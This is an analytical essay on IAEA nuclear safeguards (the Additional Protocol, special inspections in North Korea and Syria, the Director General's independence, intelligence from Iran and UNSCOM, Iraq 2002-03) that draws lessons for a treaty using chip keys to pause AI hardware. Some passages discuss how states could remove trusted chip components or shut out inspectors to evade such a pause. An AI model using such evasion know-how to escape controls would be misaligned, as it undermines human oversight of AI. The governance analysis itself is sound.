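The reform took six years from the discovery in Iraq and produced a text that no state was obliged to accept. According to the foreword to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, however, the Board required any protocol with a state that has a comprehensive agreement to contain all of the model's measures.

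### What the Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more than nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its fuel-cycle research, even where no uranium is involved. It must also declare its uranium mines, the factories that make certain sensitive items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, its exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. If Iraq had been under these rules in the 1980s, it would have had to declare the other buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have checked a false declaration by asking to enter the buildings.

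These visits are called complementary access. The Agency normally gives 24 hours' written notice, but inspectors already on a nuclear site for another purpose can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. In two hours an operator might hide documents but could not dismantle a hall of centrifuges or remove every uranium particle. During a visit, inspectors may look around, take swabs, use radiation detectors and apply seals. The Agency can also choose any location in the country for environmental sampling. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

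The Additional Protocol still gives inspectors much less freedom than they had in Iraq after the war. The Agency may not check the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Before inspectors visit a place because of a suspicion, they must usually give the state a chance to explain. The state may also ask for managed access, which lets it cover equipment or restrict the route to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful to bomb makers, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. A company that keeps the weights of an AI model (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) in its data centre would want the same protection, and managed access is probably the most useful piece of existing law to copy.

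South Korea provides some evidence that the wider declarations work. Its Protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August it disclosed that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000 without telling the Agency. The amount was tiny, but the experiment was of a sensitive kind, and the government reported it while preparing its first declaration. This was an easy case, though, because the government was willing to report what its laboratory had done. A state with a secret weapons programme should not be expected to declare it.

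When a state has both agreements in force, the Agency can work towards the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion when it has seen no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. For most other states it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. Reaching the broader conclusion usually takes several years of declarations, visits and evaluation, and the Agency renews the finding every year. A state can also lose it through no fault of its own. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) regretted that the Agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukrainian control prevented the Agency from verifying certain material.

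In return, the Agency can reduce routine inspections of a country's declared stock once it is confident that the country has no hidden plant to process stolen material. According to figures for 2024 reproduced by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion were under this lighter regime.

The broader conclusion is hard to test because it is a claim that something does not exist. No state is publicly known to have run a secret weapons programme while it held a broader conclusion. That is mildly reassuring, but a government with such a programme has a strong reason to stay out of the Protocol, so the clean record would look much the same even if the method were only moderately good.

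### Who has accepted it

In its June 2026 statement, the European Union counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 more that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force but were still under evaluation. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, bringing the number of states with both agreements to 140. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have their own protocols on narrower terms, so 146 states have a protocol in total.

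Forty-seven states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force in mid-2025, according to the IAEA. Many are small and have almost nothing to inspect, but Brazil and Argentina have enrichment technology, Egypt is building power reactors, and Saudi Arabia plans to. Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018, more than thirteen years after the Board approved its text, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) still showed no date of entry into force at the end of 2024. Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the non-proliferation treaty, accept safeguards only on particular items. Iran applied the Protocol for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped for the second time in February 2021.

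Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards because it believes the Protocol is voluntary and voluntary measures should not become obligations. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments of this kind until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. South Africa, which gave up a small nuclear arsenal, has a Protocol and wants all other states to have one, but it also regards the decision as voluntary. A draft final document from a review conference of the treaty expressed this common ground, saying that joining is a state's "sovereign decision" and that the Protocol binds the state legally once in force.

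Some states had even weaker arrangements. A small quantities protocol, which is separate from the Additional Protocol, suspends most safeguards duties for a country with little or no nuclear material. Its original version also suspended the country's first report on its material and the Agency's right to carry out inspections. The Agency therefore accepted these countries' claims to have little or no material without being able to inspect them. The Board replaced the text in 2005 but could not replace the agreements already signed, and thirteen states still used the old version in June 2025. Saudi Arabia gave it up only the year before. JAEA's table shows that the Agency refused to draw any conclusion for fifteen such states for 2024, whereas for 2023 it had refused none on that ground.

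### Special inspections in North Korea and Syria

The 1971 rules did allow the Agency to seek access to undeclared places by requesting a special inspection if it considers a state's information inadequate. Access beyond the declared sites requires the state's agreement, but if the Board decides the matter is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay. The Agency used this procedure in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of the government that had replaced the communist dictatorship, and learned that the old regime had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium.

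North Korea was the first unwilling subject. Its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took swabs at the plant. Reactor plutonium partly decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. The particles had different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for waste from plutonium separation. Samples of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea really had.

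On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two places. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The Board supported Blix later that month, and on 12 March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty. The Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal put off the special inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the following month and tested a bomb in 2006.

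The IAEA did excellent technical work in this case, using a few swab samples to detect a false declaration within months of its first visit. The legal procedure also worked as written until the government refused. After that, the outcome depended on what the United States and the Security Council would offer or threaten.

Fourteen years later the Agency faced a similar choice over Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor that it said was a nearly finished reactor. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria denied the accusation and refused further access to the site and to three other places thought to be connected to it. The case fitted the conditions for a special inspection fairly well, but neither Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, nor his successor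 Yukiya Amano requested one. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 without a special inspection.

Neither man is known to have published a full account of his reasons, so they have to be inferred. Syria would almost certainly have refused, as North Korea had, and a second refusal without consequences would have made the procedure look even weaker. The evidence at the bombed site was also already gone. But a formal request would have put the refusal on record and kept the procedure from falling into disuse. In the more than thirty years since the North Korean case, the Agency has not demanded another special inspection from an unwilling state.

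Evidence from 2026 helps in judging that choice. Inspectors were able to sample the three connected sites in 2024, and at one they found uranium particles consistent with processing ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and its successor promised unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the Agency about a further site that nobody had declared. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and concluded that the rods were made in Syria. One of the other sites was connected with "planned reprocessing activities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so Assad's officials had apparently meant to extract plutonium from the fuel as well.

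A special inspection in 2009 might have found traces at the place where Syria processed its uranium, but it would probably have missed the fuel itself, because the Agency seems not to have known where it was until the letter arrived. The fuel stayed hidden for nearly nineteen years, through a civil war, and came to light because the government changed. The Board ended Syria's non-compliance by consensus on 9 September 2026 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The Syrian foreign minister stressed that his country had opened the reactor site "on its own initiative and by its sovereign decision" (TASS, *Syria grants IAEA access to nuclear facility in Deir ez-Zor*). The European Union (2026) had already urged Syria to conclude an Additional Protocol, which would make some of that access a legal duty.

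### What the nuclear-weapon states offer

The non-proliferation treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary-offer agreement. The state lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, the Agency selects a few, and the state can withdraw facilities or material from safeguards. The United States and Britain first made such offers in 1967 to reassure countries like West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage. The Agency has no reason to look for diversion in the five states, because they are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

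The Agency therefore inspects very little in the five states. JAEA's table for 2024 shows material under safeguards at ten selected facilities in all five combined. That was less than one percent of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations the Agency's inspectors covered worldwide that year, although the five states operate more than half of the world's power reactors. The Agency's annual finding for these states is that the material either remained in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements permit.

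The five nuclear-weapon states also chose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept, an option that other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have. The American version, in force since 2009, contains the measures in the Model Additional Protocol but lets the United States exclude anything of direct national security significance. China's version, in force since 2002, mainly covers reporting on its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

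The United States and China are also the leading AI powers. The IAEA has never had to establish whether either was hiding something, and it has never demanded entry to a site that either wanted to keep closed. Its experience of unwilling governments comes from Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran, all far weaker countries, and several of them resisted for years. The record therefore offers almost no evidence on whether an international body could inspect an American or Chinese military data centre.

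Other treaties offer better evidence on that point. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to strong and weak states, and under it international inspectors watched the United States destroy its declared stockpile until the work finished in 2023. Powerful states can evidently accept foreign inspectors at military sites when they have already decided to give up the weapon. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has.

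### Consent and a chip-key treaty

Buterin's scheme would need less consent than safeguards in one respect, because no government has to agree to a pause once the chips are in place. But governments would first have to require the trusted component in every industrial AI chip, and then keep admitting inspectors to check that nobody has removed it or brought in hardware without it. North Korea and Syria refused the IAEA this kind of access.

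A state would lose little by refusing inspections under this design. The signatures are public and work on every machine, so a country that expelled the inspectors would still receive them and lose no computing power. It could then alter its chips unobserved and keep running them during any later pause. The other parties could respond by withholding the signature, but that would stop their own chips while the offender's altered chips kept running, so hardly anyone would believe a threat to do so over a single refusal of access.

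Designers could issue separate signatures for each country, so that a state without inspections received none. This would give the key holder a proportionate penalty, which the IAEA has always lacked. It would also remove the property that Buterin values most, since a body that can switch off one country's chips can also exempt another's. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between punishing refusal and treating every country alike, and the choice would be harder because the states most able to refuse would be among them.

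The key holder would also need a rule for missing information. When the Agency cannot verify something, it reports that it cannot draw a conclusion, as it did for the fifteen small states in 2024, and no activity has to shut down. A key holder that decides every week whether to sign cannot defer in this way. If it refuses to sign whenever it lacks access, any government that shuts out inspectors can halt the world's AI hardware, and a local dispute could cause a wrongful stop. If it signs unless it has evidence of danger, a laboratory with something to hide benefits from refusing inspectors, and wrongful continuation becomes more likely where the danger is greatest. A grace period would help in both cases, but only if the treaty fixed its length before anyone could refuse access.

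The nuclear precedent suggests that drafters should put strong access rights into the original treaty. The IAEA started with weak ones and has spent almost thirty years asking states to accept the rest, one at a time. A chip-key treaty with optional inspections would probably be strengthened just as slowly, and a pause of one or two years would be over long before the last important state had signed. The drafters could also make entry into force depend on the United States and China accepting the full rules, including at military sites. That condition might prevent any treaty, but a treaty that relied on voluntary offers from those two would leave much of the relevant hardware unchecked.

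Suppliers have some power to get buyers to accept inspection. The United Arab Emirates accepted the Additional Protocol and renounced enrichment as part of its nuclear cooperation with the United States. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than reactors do, so suppliers could make inspection a condition of sale for most of the world. This would work least well on China, which is developing its own AI chips, and on the United States, whose companies design most other advanced chips.

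## The Director General's independence and the use of national intelligence

Once a state lets inspectors in, the Director General decides how they use that access and what to report to the Board. His office also receives intelligence that governments provide about one another. A Director General who favoured one government could help it considerably without changing any measurements, by choosing which doubts to pursue and how strongly to word them.

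### What protects the office

A new Director General swears aloud, at a public meeting of the General Conference, to follow Article VII's ban on outside instructions and to act "with the interest of the Agency only in view". The IAEA's staff regulations require everyone else in the Secretariat to swear the same oath. The Statute contains no procedure for removing a Director General who breaks it, so the oath's force depends largely on who is appointed and what they want to do next.

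A candidate for Director General needs two-thirds of the Board's votes. If all 35 members vote, that means 24 votes, so twelve states can block anyone. On one ballot in October 2019, the Romanian Cornel Feruta received 17 votes and Grossi 16, the IAEA announced at the time. Grossi, who had early American and Brazilian support, then won with exactly 24. Close contests like this give every Board member bargaining power, and candidates spend months asking governments what they want.

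Keeping the job is much easier than getting it. The Statute sets no limit on the number of four-year terms. The first Director General was an American who served one term, after which governments wanted somebody from a neutral country, according to InDepthNews. The next three served for 20, 16 and 12 years. The Board reappointed Amano by acclamation in 2013 and reappointed him again in 2017, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI 2021). It reappointed Grossi by acclamation in 2023. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei, with whom it had clashed over Iraq, and found almost no support. A sitting Director General can evidently keep the job despite opposition from the strongest member, which is the best argument for the arrangement.

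### The Amano cables

In late 2010, newspapers working with WikiLeaks released American diplomatic cables about Amano, a Japanese diplomat who had won the 2009 election with American backing. In October 2009, weeks before he took office, the US mission in Vienna reported that he had called himself "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He had also warned the Americans that he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent. In an earlier cable, the diplomats described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

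In his public answers, Amano did not discuss what he had told the Americans, and he maintained that the Agency was impartial and based its reports on technical evidence.

The cables are second-hand. Ambassadors like to report success, and Amano, who had just won a close election, had reason to flatter his supporters. His conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. His first report on Iran, in February 2010, was noticeably blunter than ElBaradei's had been, though it drew on much the same files. But after President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Amano kept reporting that Iran was respecting the agreement's limits, although the US government would have preferred a different finding.

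Amano most likely shared American priorities and did not need instructions. The oath does not cover that case. If the head of an agency holding the keys sincerely agreed with one AI power about which dangers were real, weighing that power's evidence more generously would break no rule, but the other powers would notice.

### Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025. To win, he needed at least nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. These five also sit on the IAEA's Board, where the United States, Britain and France usually press for action against Iran while Russia and China resist it. Grossi was therefore reporting on Iran to governments that could veto his candidacy.

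He also campaigned on his work. At a hustings in London in May, he cited his experience of mediation as proof that the UN could do more in wars, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). That experience included arranging local ceasefires so that engineers could repair Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russia has occupied since 2022. Iran had accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack it in June 2025 by repeatedly saying he could not be sure that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. That dispute began before his nomination, so his candidacy cannot explain it.

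It is hard to say which way Grossi's ambition would have pushed him. According to press reports summarised by the Albanian news site Albeu, China had reservations because he was close to Washington, and Moscow thought his role in Ukraine exceeded his authority. Yet in April the Kremlin's spokesman had said that Russia knew him "from a very good side", according to the Russian outlet Life. A candidate who needs all five permanent members of the Security Council to tolerate him has reason to avoid offending any of them, and the head of an inspectorate might do that by softening a report's wording or delaying its release. Nobody has shown that Grossi did either, but an outsider would struggle to detect it, which is a reason to prevent the conflict of interest in advance.

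Grossi's support rose and then fell, while opposition to him grew. The first informal poll, on 30 July 2026, gave him seven votes in favour and two against (ETV Bharat, *Costa Rica's Rebeca Grynspan Emerges Frontrunner In First Informal UNSC Poll*, 2026). By early November the count was nine to four. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had seven in favour and eight against, with two permanent members backing him and three opposed (Wagenheim, *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, 2026). The ballots do not show which three. In early December the Council had still not recommended anyone, and two diplomats told Reuters that Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates appeared close to winning (The Straits Times, *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). Grossi remained both a candidate and Director General.

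One of the other candidates, Ivonne Baki, proposed a single five-year term for the next Secretary-General, so that the holder could make hard decisions without thinking about re-election (Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*). A key holder could apply the same rule to its head, but it would also need to ban the head from seeking other international posts for some years afterwards, because a single term alone would not have addressed Grossi's case.

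### The Ferapontov appointment

In September 2026 the Agency suspended Mikhail Chudakov, the Russian head of its Department of Nuclear Energy, after an ethics investigation into a book he had published under a pseudonym. On 16 November Grossi wrote to the Board proposing to replace him with Alexei Ferapontov, deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for his part in efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026).

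Ukraine's foreign minister called the nomination "categorically unacceptable". Kyiv also said Grossi had a conflict of interest because Russia could veto his bid for the UN post (UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026)). Russian diplomats said some Western members of the Board objected too. Their objections had little legal weight because the Statute makes the Director General responsible for appointing staff. Russia announced on 21 November that Grossi had approved Ferapontov. Three days later the Agency had not confirmed this, according to YAC News' *Grossi names sanctioned Russian regulator as IAEA deputy* (2026). Ukraine demanded that Grossi reverse the decision and the European Union expressed regret, but he defended it in a BBC interview as a routine personnel matter. Ferapontov is due to start in early 2027.

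Grossi says in his defence that he appoints individuals, who must then act independently of their governments. He also noted that the previous holder of the post was Russian. Russians have held it for most of the time since 1982, according to the Russian magazine Profil, much as Americans have usually run the Agency's management department. These customs make it hard to believe that nationality played no part. They also weaken the suspicion of a bargain, because Grossi would have been under pressure to pick a Russian even if he had no plans to leave Vienna. But they do not explain why he chose one whom a member state had sanctioned over an occupied nuclear plant. No evidence of a deal has come out. If there was one, it did not work, since opposition to Grossi in the Council doubled within the month, although Nusseibeh's rise probably accounts for part of that.

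The practical damage is limited because Ferapontov's department promotes nuclear power and does not run inspections. An agency holding the key would be smaller, with one dangerous asset. If great powers came to treat particular senior posts there as their own, those posts would sooner or later include the one that supervises the key.

### Testing the documents on Iran

The IAEA has no intelligence service of its own, but Article VIII of its Statute invites members to share information they think would help. A national intelligence service that does so decides when to share the information and whether to give the Agency copies or only show documents on a screen. The United States briefed the Agency on Syria's reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed it, and ElBaradei complained that inspectors had lost the chance to establish the facts.

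The most disputed case began in 2004, when American intelligence obtained about a thousand pages of documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop. The documents described tests of high explosives, a small uranium-conversion project and changes to the nose of a missile so that it could carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. American officials showed them to ElBaradei and his senior staff in July 2005.

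Agency staff compared the names, dates and organisations in the papers with what inspectors had learned in Iran and with records of Iranian purchases abroad. Weapons specialists judged whether the engineering made sense. Staff also looked for separate sources and interviewed people from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold Iran centrifuge technology. In the annex to its November 2011 report, the Agency cited information from more than ten member states as well as its own, and judged the information "overall, credible".

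Iran could examine only part of the evidence. In 2008 the Agency told the Board that it had seen some of the documents but did not possess them, and so could not give them to Iran. Iran replied with 117 pages that dismissed the material as forged, while accepting that some of the people and organisations in it were real. ElBaradei asked the governments concerned to let him share more. They had reason to refuse, because a copy can reveal who leaked the document. But without copies, even an innocent government could not have checked the files for signs of forgery.

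Some outside critics thought the Agency had been fooled. The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the missile drawings showed an old nose shape that Iran was already replacing. He took this as a sign of forgery because he thought an Iranian engineer would not have made that mistake. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had helped run the Agency's inspections in Iraq, made the narrower argument in a 2012 Bloomberg column that the annex contained only three indications that weapons work had continued after 2004. Two came from unnamed member states, so readers could not evaluate them, and he considered the third, a paper on neutron sources, suspect. Later that year the Associated Press published a leaked graph of a simulated nuclear explosion, which a diplomat said the Agency had used in the annex. Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, found that the graph's curves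 were inconsistent with each other by an enormous factor.

Defenders such as Olli Heinonen, who ran the safeguards department until 2010, replied that the assessment never rested on one document or one country. In its final assessment of December 2015, the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. Kelley was right that the later evidence was thin, but the earlier evidence has held up better than Porter's forgery theory would predict.

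In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took an archive that Israel said contained 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. A sceptic could discount this too, since Israel had a strong motive to embarrass Iran. That September Prime Minister Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad, and urged Amano to inspect it. Amano answered that the Agency "does not take any information at face value". Inspectors took swabs there in February 2019, and in November the Agency reported finding particles of processed uranium. Swabs taken at two more undeclared sites in 2020 also contained uranium. Iran suggested that outsiders might have planted the uranium, but offered no evidence that satisfied the Agency.

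The swabs gave the Agency its own laboratory results, which it could put to Iran without exposing a source. Until then it had to persuade people that somebody else's documents were genuine. Now even those who doubted Israel's motives had to explain the uranium. This is the best use the Agency has made of national intelligence. The finding was published about 58 weeks after Netanyahu's speech.

### UNSCOM

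Intelligence can also flow the other way. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them. Iraq moved documents and equipment just ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM asked American, British and Israeli intelligence for help.

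From 1996, with the approval of UNSCOM's leadership, inspectors in Baghdad used scanners to record the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services, hoping to learn how they hid things. In 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with an automatic system, decoded the traffic itself and decided which results UNSCOM would receive. UNSCOM's leaders had not approved another operation. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American engineers had hidden antennas in the relay masts for UNSCOM's own remote cameras and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years.

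The evidence consists of detailed newspaper reports based on accounts from American officials, and public statements by former inspectors, chiefly the American Scott Ritter. This is much stronger than an accusation by Baghdad alone. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that the United States and other governments had also tried to steer inspections towards their own interests, including finding out where Saddam Hussein was. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in after American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998.

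Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies. This was true, and it gave Iraq a respectable reason to refuse them access, although Iraq was also hiding things from them. When the UN set up a successor body, it paid the inspectors itself, and Blix, who led the body, insisted that intelligence pass only from governments to inspectors.

### Leaks and Iran's accusations

The Statute forbids IAEA staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work, and safeguards agreements repeat the duty. The Agency can dismiss staff who break it but cannot prosecute them.

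Iran has often accused the Agency of passing information to its enemies. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists or engineers connected with nuclear work. After the last murder Iran told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that documents taken from Israel showed the Agency had supplied scientists' names. No independent examination has confirmed this claim. Israel also had other ways of learning names. In 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that named Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived an attack in 2010, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020. But inspectors know who works where, so the Agency cannot prove that no information ever leaked.

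The Director General's confidential reports on Iran usually reach journalists within hours of reaching member states. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained a document Iran had given the Agency describing its long-term enrichment plans, and Iran protested. Iran has also benefited from leaks. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that papers in the stolen archive showed that Iranian officials had secret IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare answers for inspectors. The Agency later reported that it had conclusive evidence of Iran collecting its confidential documents.

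### A tip about a rival's training run

Suppose one AI power tells a key holder that a laboratory in a rival country is about to finish training a system nobody will be able to control. The power's officials show the key holder's staff some internal messages on a laptop, take the laptop home, and say their source will go to prison if the rival sees the messages.

Suppose the chance of a dangerous run at that laboratory is 5 percent before such a tip. Suppose also that the accuser would bring this kind of evidence 80 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 20 percent of the time, through error or malice, if it were not. The tip then raises the chance to about 17 percent. A second, independent tip of the same quality would raise it to about 46 percent. But if ten governments repeat what they learned from the same laptop, the chance stays at about 17 percent.

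The key holder could send its own inspectors after the first tip. If their method detects a dangerous run 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, a positive result raises the probability of a dangerous run from 17 to 65 percent, and a negative result lowers it to about 2 percent. The inspection changes the probability more than a second government's report would, and the key holder can show the result to the accused. At Turquzabad, the IAEA used a tip to decide where to look and based its conclusions on what its inspectors found. The same method seems right for AI.

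A key holder would have less time to investigate than the IAEA has, because uranium particles stay in the soil for years, whereas an operator can delete a training run's logs in minutes. During the 58 weeks between Netanyahu's speech and the Agency's finding, a key holder would have had to decide 58 times whether to sign. It would need inspectors who could arrive within days, and a rule for what to do in the meantime. Requiring the key holder to show the accused all the evidence before withholding a signature would protect innocent laboratories, but intelligence services would then keep their best sources to themselves.

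A government that accuses Iran loses nothing if the Agency believes it, but under Buterin's all-or-nothing signature, a government that persuades a key holder to stop AI chips loses the use of its own as well. This should discourage accusations, true or false, by any government with many chips to lose. A country that is behind gives up little in a pause and may gain time to catch up. The key holder should therefore expect the governments with the least computing power to be the most eager accusers, and a leading power with good evidence about its rival to stay silent if it wants to keep its own machines running.

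## Iraq 2002-03: findings made under pressure

In the autumn of 2002 the United States, the IAEA's largest funder, accused Iraq of rebuilding the nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had dismantled in the 1990s. In that October's National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. Their "compelling evidence" was Iraq's pursuit of high-strength aluminium tubes, according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President Bush later appointed to explain how the agencies had gone wrong. The IAEA spent the winter checking the accusation in Iraq. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, it reported that it had found no sign of a revived programme.

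### A hundred days of inspections

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002 by 15 votes to none. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". According to the text in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), inspectors could enter any site at once, including Saddam Hussein's palaces. They could freeze traffic around a site, interview anyone in private, even abroad, and close any plant that made prohibited items. Although the vote was unanimous, Council members never settled which violations would justify an attack.

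The IAEA handled the nuclear questions, while the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the successor to UNSCOM, handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA before ElBaradei, ran UNMOVIC, which also supplied the IAEA's aircraft, vehicles, radios and medical support. The IAEA had depended on UNSCOM in the same way, so it had to leave Iraq when UNSCOM pulled out in December 1998.

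For the next four years the Agency could visit only once a year, to check a store of uranium unsuitable for weapons. ElBaradei told the Council that satellite images and other remote analysis could not replace inspectors, and that the Agency had therefore reached no conclusion about Iraq's compliance after 1998.

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. ElBaradei reported to the Security Council on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003. The IAEA published his statements as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

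| Report | Inspections to date | Locations | Aluminium tubes | Uranium from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 139 | 106 | Consistent with rockets, and unsuitable for centrifuges unless modified | Not enough information |
| 14 February | 177 | 125 | Still open; Iraq must explain the tight tolerances | New information just received |
| 7 March | 218 | 141 | Not likely to have been for centrifuges | Documents not authentic |

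Inspectors averaged just over two inspections a day for a hundred days. They went to every site where satellite images showed new or altered buildings, including eight that foreign governments had named as suspect, and found no nuclear work. At most of the sites, the equipment had decayed so badly that restarting would have required substantial renovation, according to the IAEA's full January report (2003). In the three weeks before 7 March, a vehicle with radiation detectors covered about 2,000 km and surveyed more than 75 facilities, including army camps and weapons factories.

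Interviews produced less. The first three scientists the Agency asked to see alone refused to talk without an Iraqi official present. By mid-February four scientists had agreed to private interviews, but they taped the conversations and kept the tapes, presumably to prove to their own government what they had said. By 7 March only two had spoken without a tape recorder. Witnesses still living under Saddam Hussein could not speak freely, so the Agency relied more on objects and documents.

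Inspectors could not resolve every question. Iraq said it had used 32 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive that can also set off a nuclear bomb, in quarries. Inspectors found records of the HMX being moved, but they could not examine the explosive because, by Iraq's account, it had been detonated. ElBaradei told the Council that the Agency might never reach a conclusion about it.

### The aluminium tubes

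American agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. Albright (2003), a physicist who follows nuclear programmes, put the total that Iraq sought at over 100,000. The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy, with an anodised (chemically hardened) surface. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with a wall 3.3 mm thick. Iraq's specification allowed an outer diameter up to 0.1 mm below 81 mm, but not above it. UN rules prohibited Iraq from buying such tubes, whatever they were for.

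A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. The rotor must be strong and very evenly made. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought only a centrifuge programme would need such an alloy and such precision, and argued that the price Iraq had paid was too high for ordinary rocket parts.

The wall thickness pointed the other way. In a thin spinning tube the stress on the metal is approximately

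stress = density × (speed of the wall)²

For this alloy, which weighs about 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre and starts to deform at about 500 million pascals, the limit is roughly 420 metres per second. An 81 mm tube reaches that speed at about 1,650 turns a second. Thickness does not appear in the formula, so a thicker wall doesn't let the rotor spin any faster, and it makes extra weight for the bearings and motor to carry. Centrifuge designers therefore want a wall of about a millimetre or less. A rocket motor has to contain the pressure of burning propellant, and there

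stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

so doubling the thickness halves the stress. A wall of 3.3 mm makes good sense in a rocket and very little in a centrifuge.

Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, considered the rocket explanation more plausible. They pointed out that Iraq had declared a stockpile of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy to inspectors in 1996, and that it had used similar tubes in its Nasser-81 rocket. According to a Brookings analysis, an American manufacturer also quoted the department a higher price than Iraq had agreed to pay, which undermined the argument from price. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented, but the CIA's view prevailed in the estimate.

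The IAEA had the advantage of access to the rocket factories. Its inspectors confirmed that Iraq was making 81 mm rockets, took samples of the tubes, and compared purchasing contracts with what engineers said in interviews. Iraq said it had imported 160,000 unanodised tubes in 1988 and 1989 and that most of them had corroded in storage. This accounted for the anodising but did not explain why a cheap unguided rocket needed tolerances of a tenth of a millimetre. In mid-February, ElBaradei told the Council that the question was still open.

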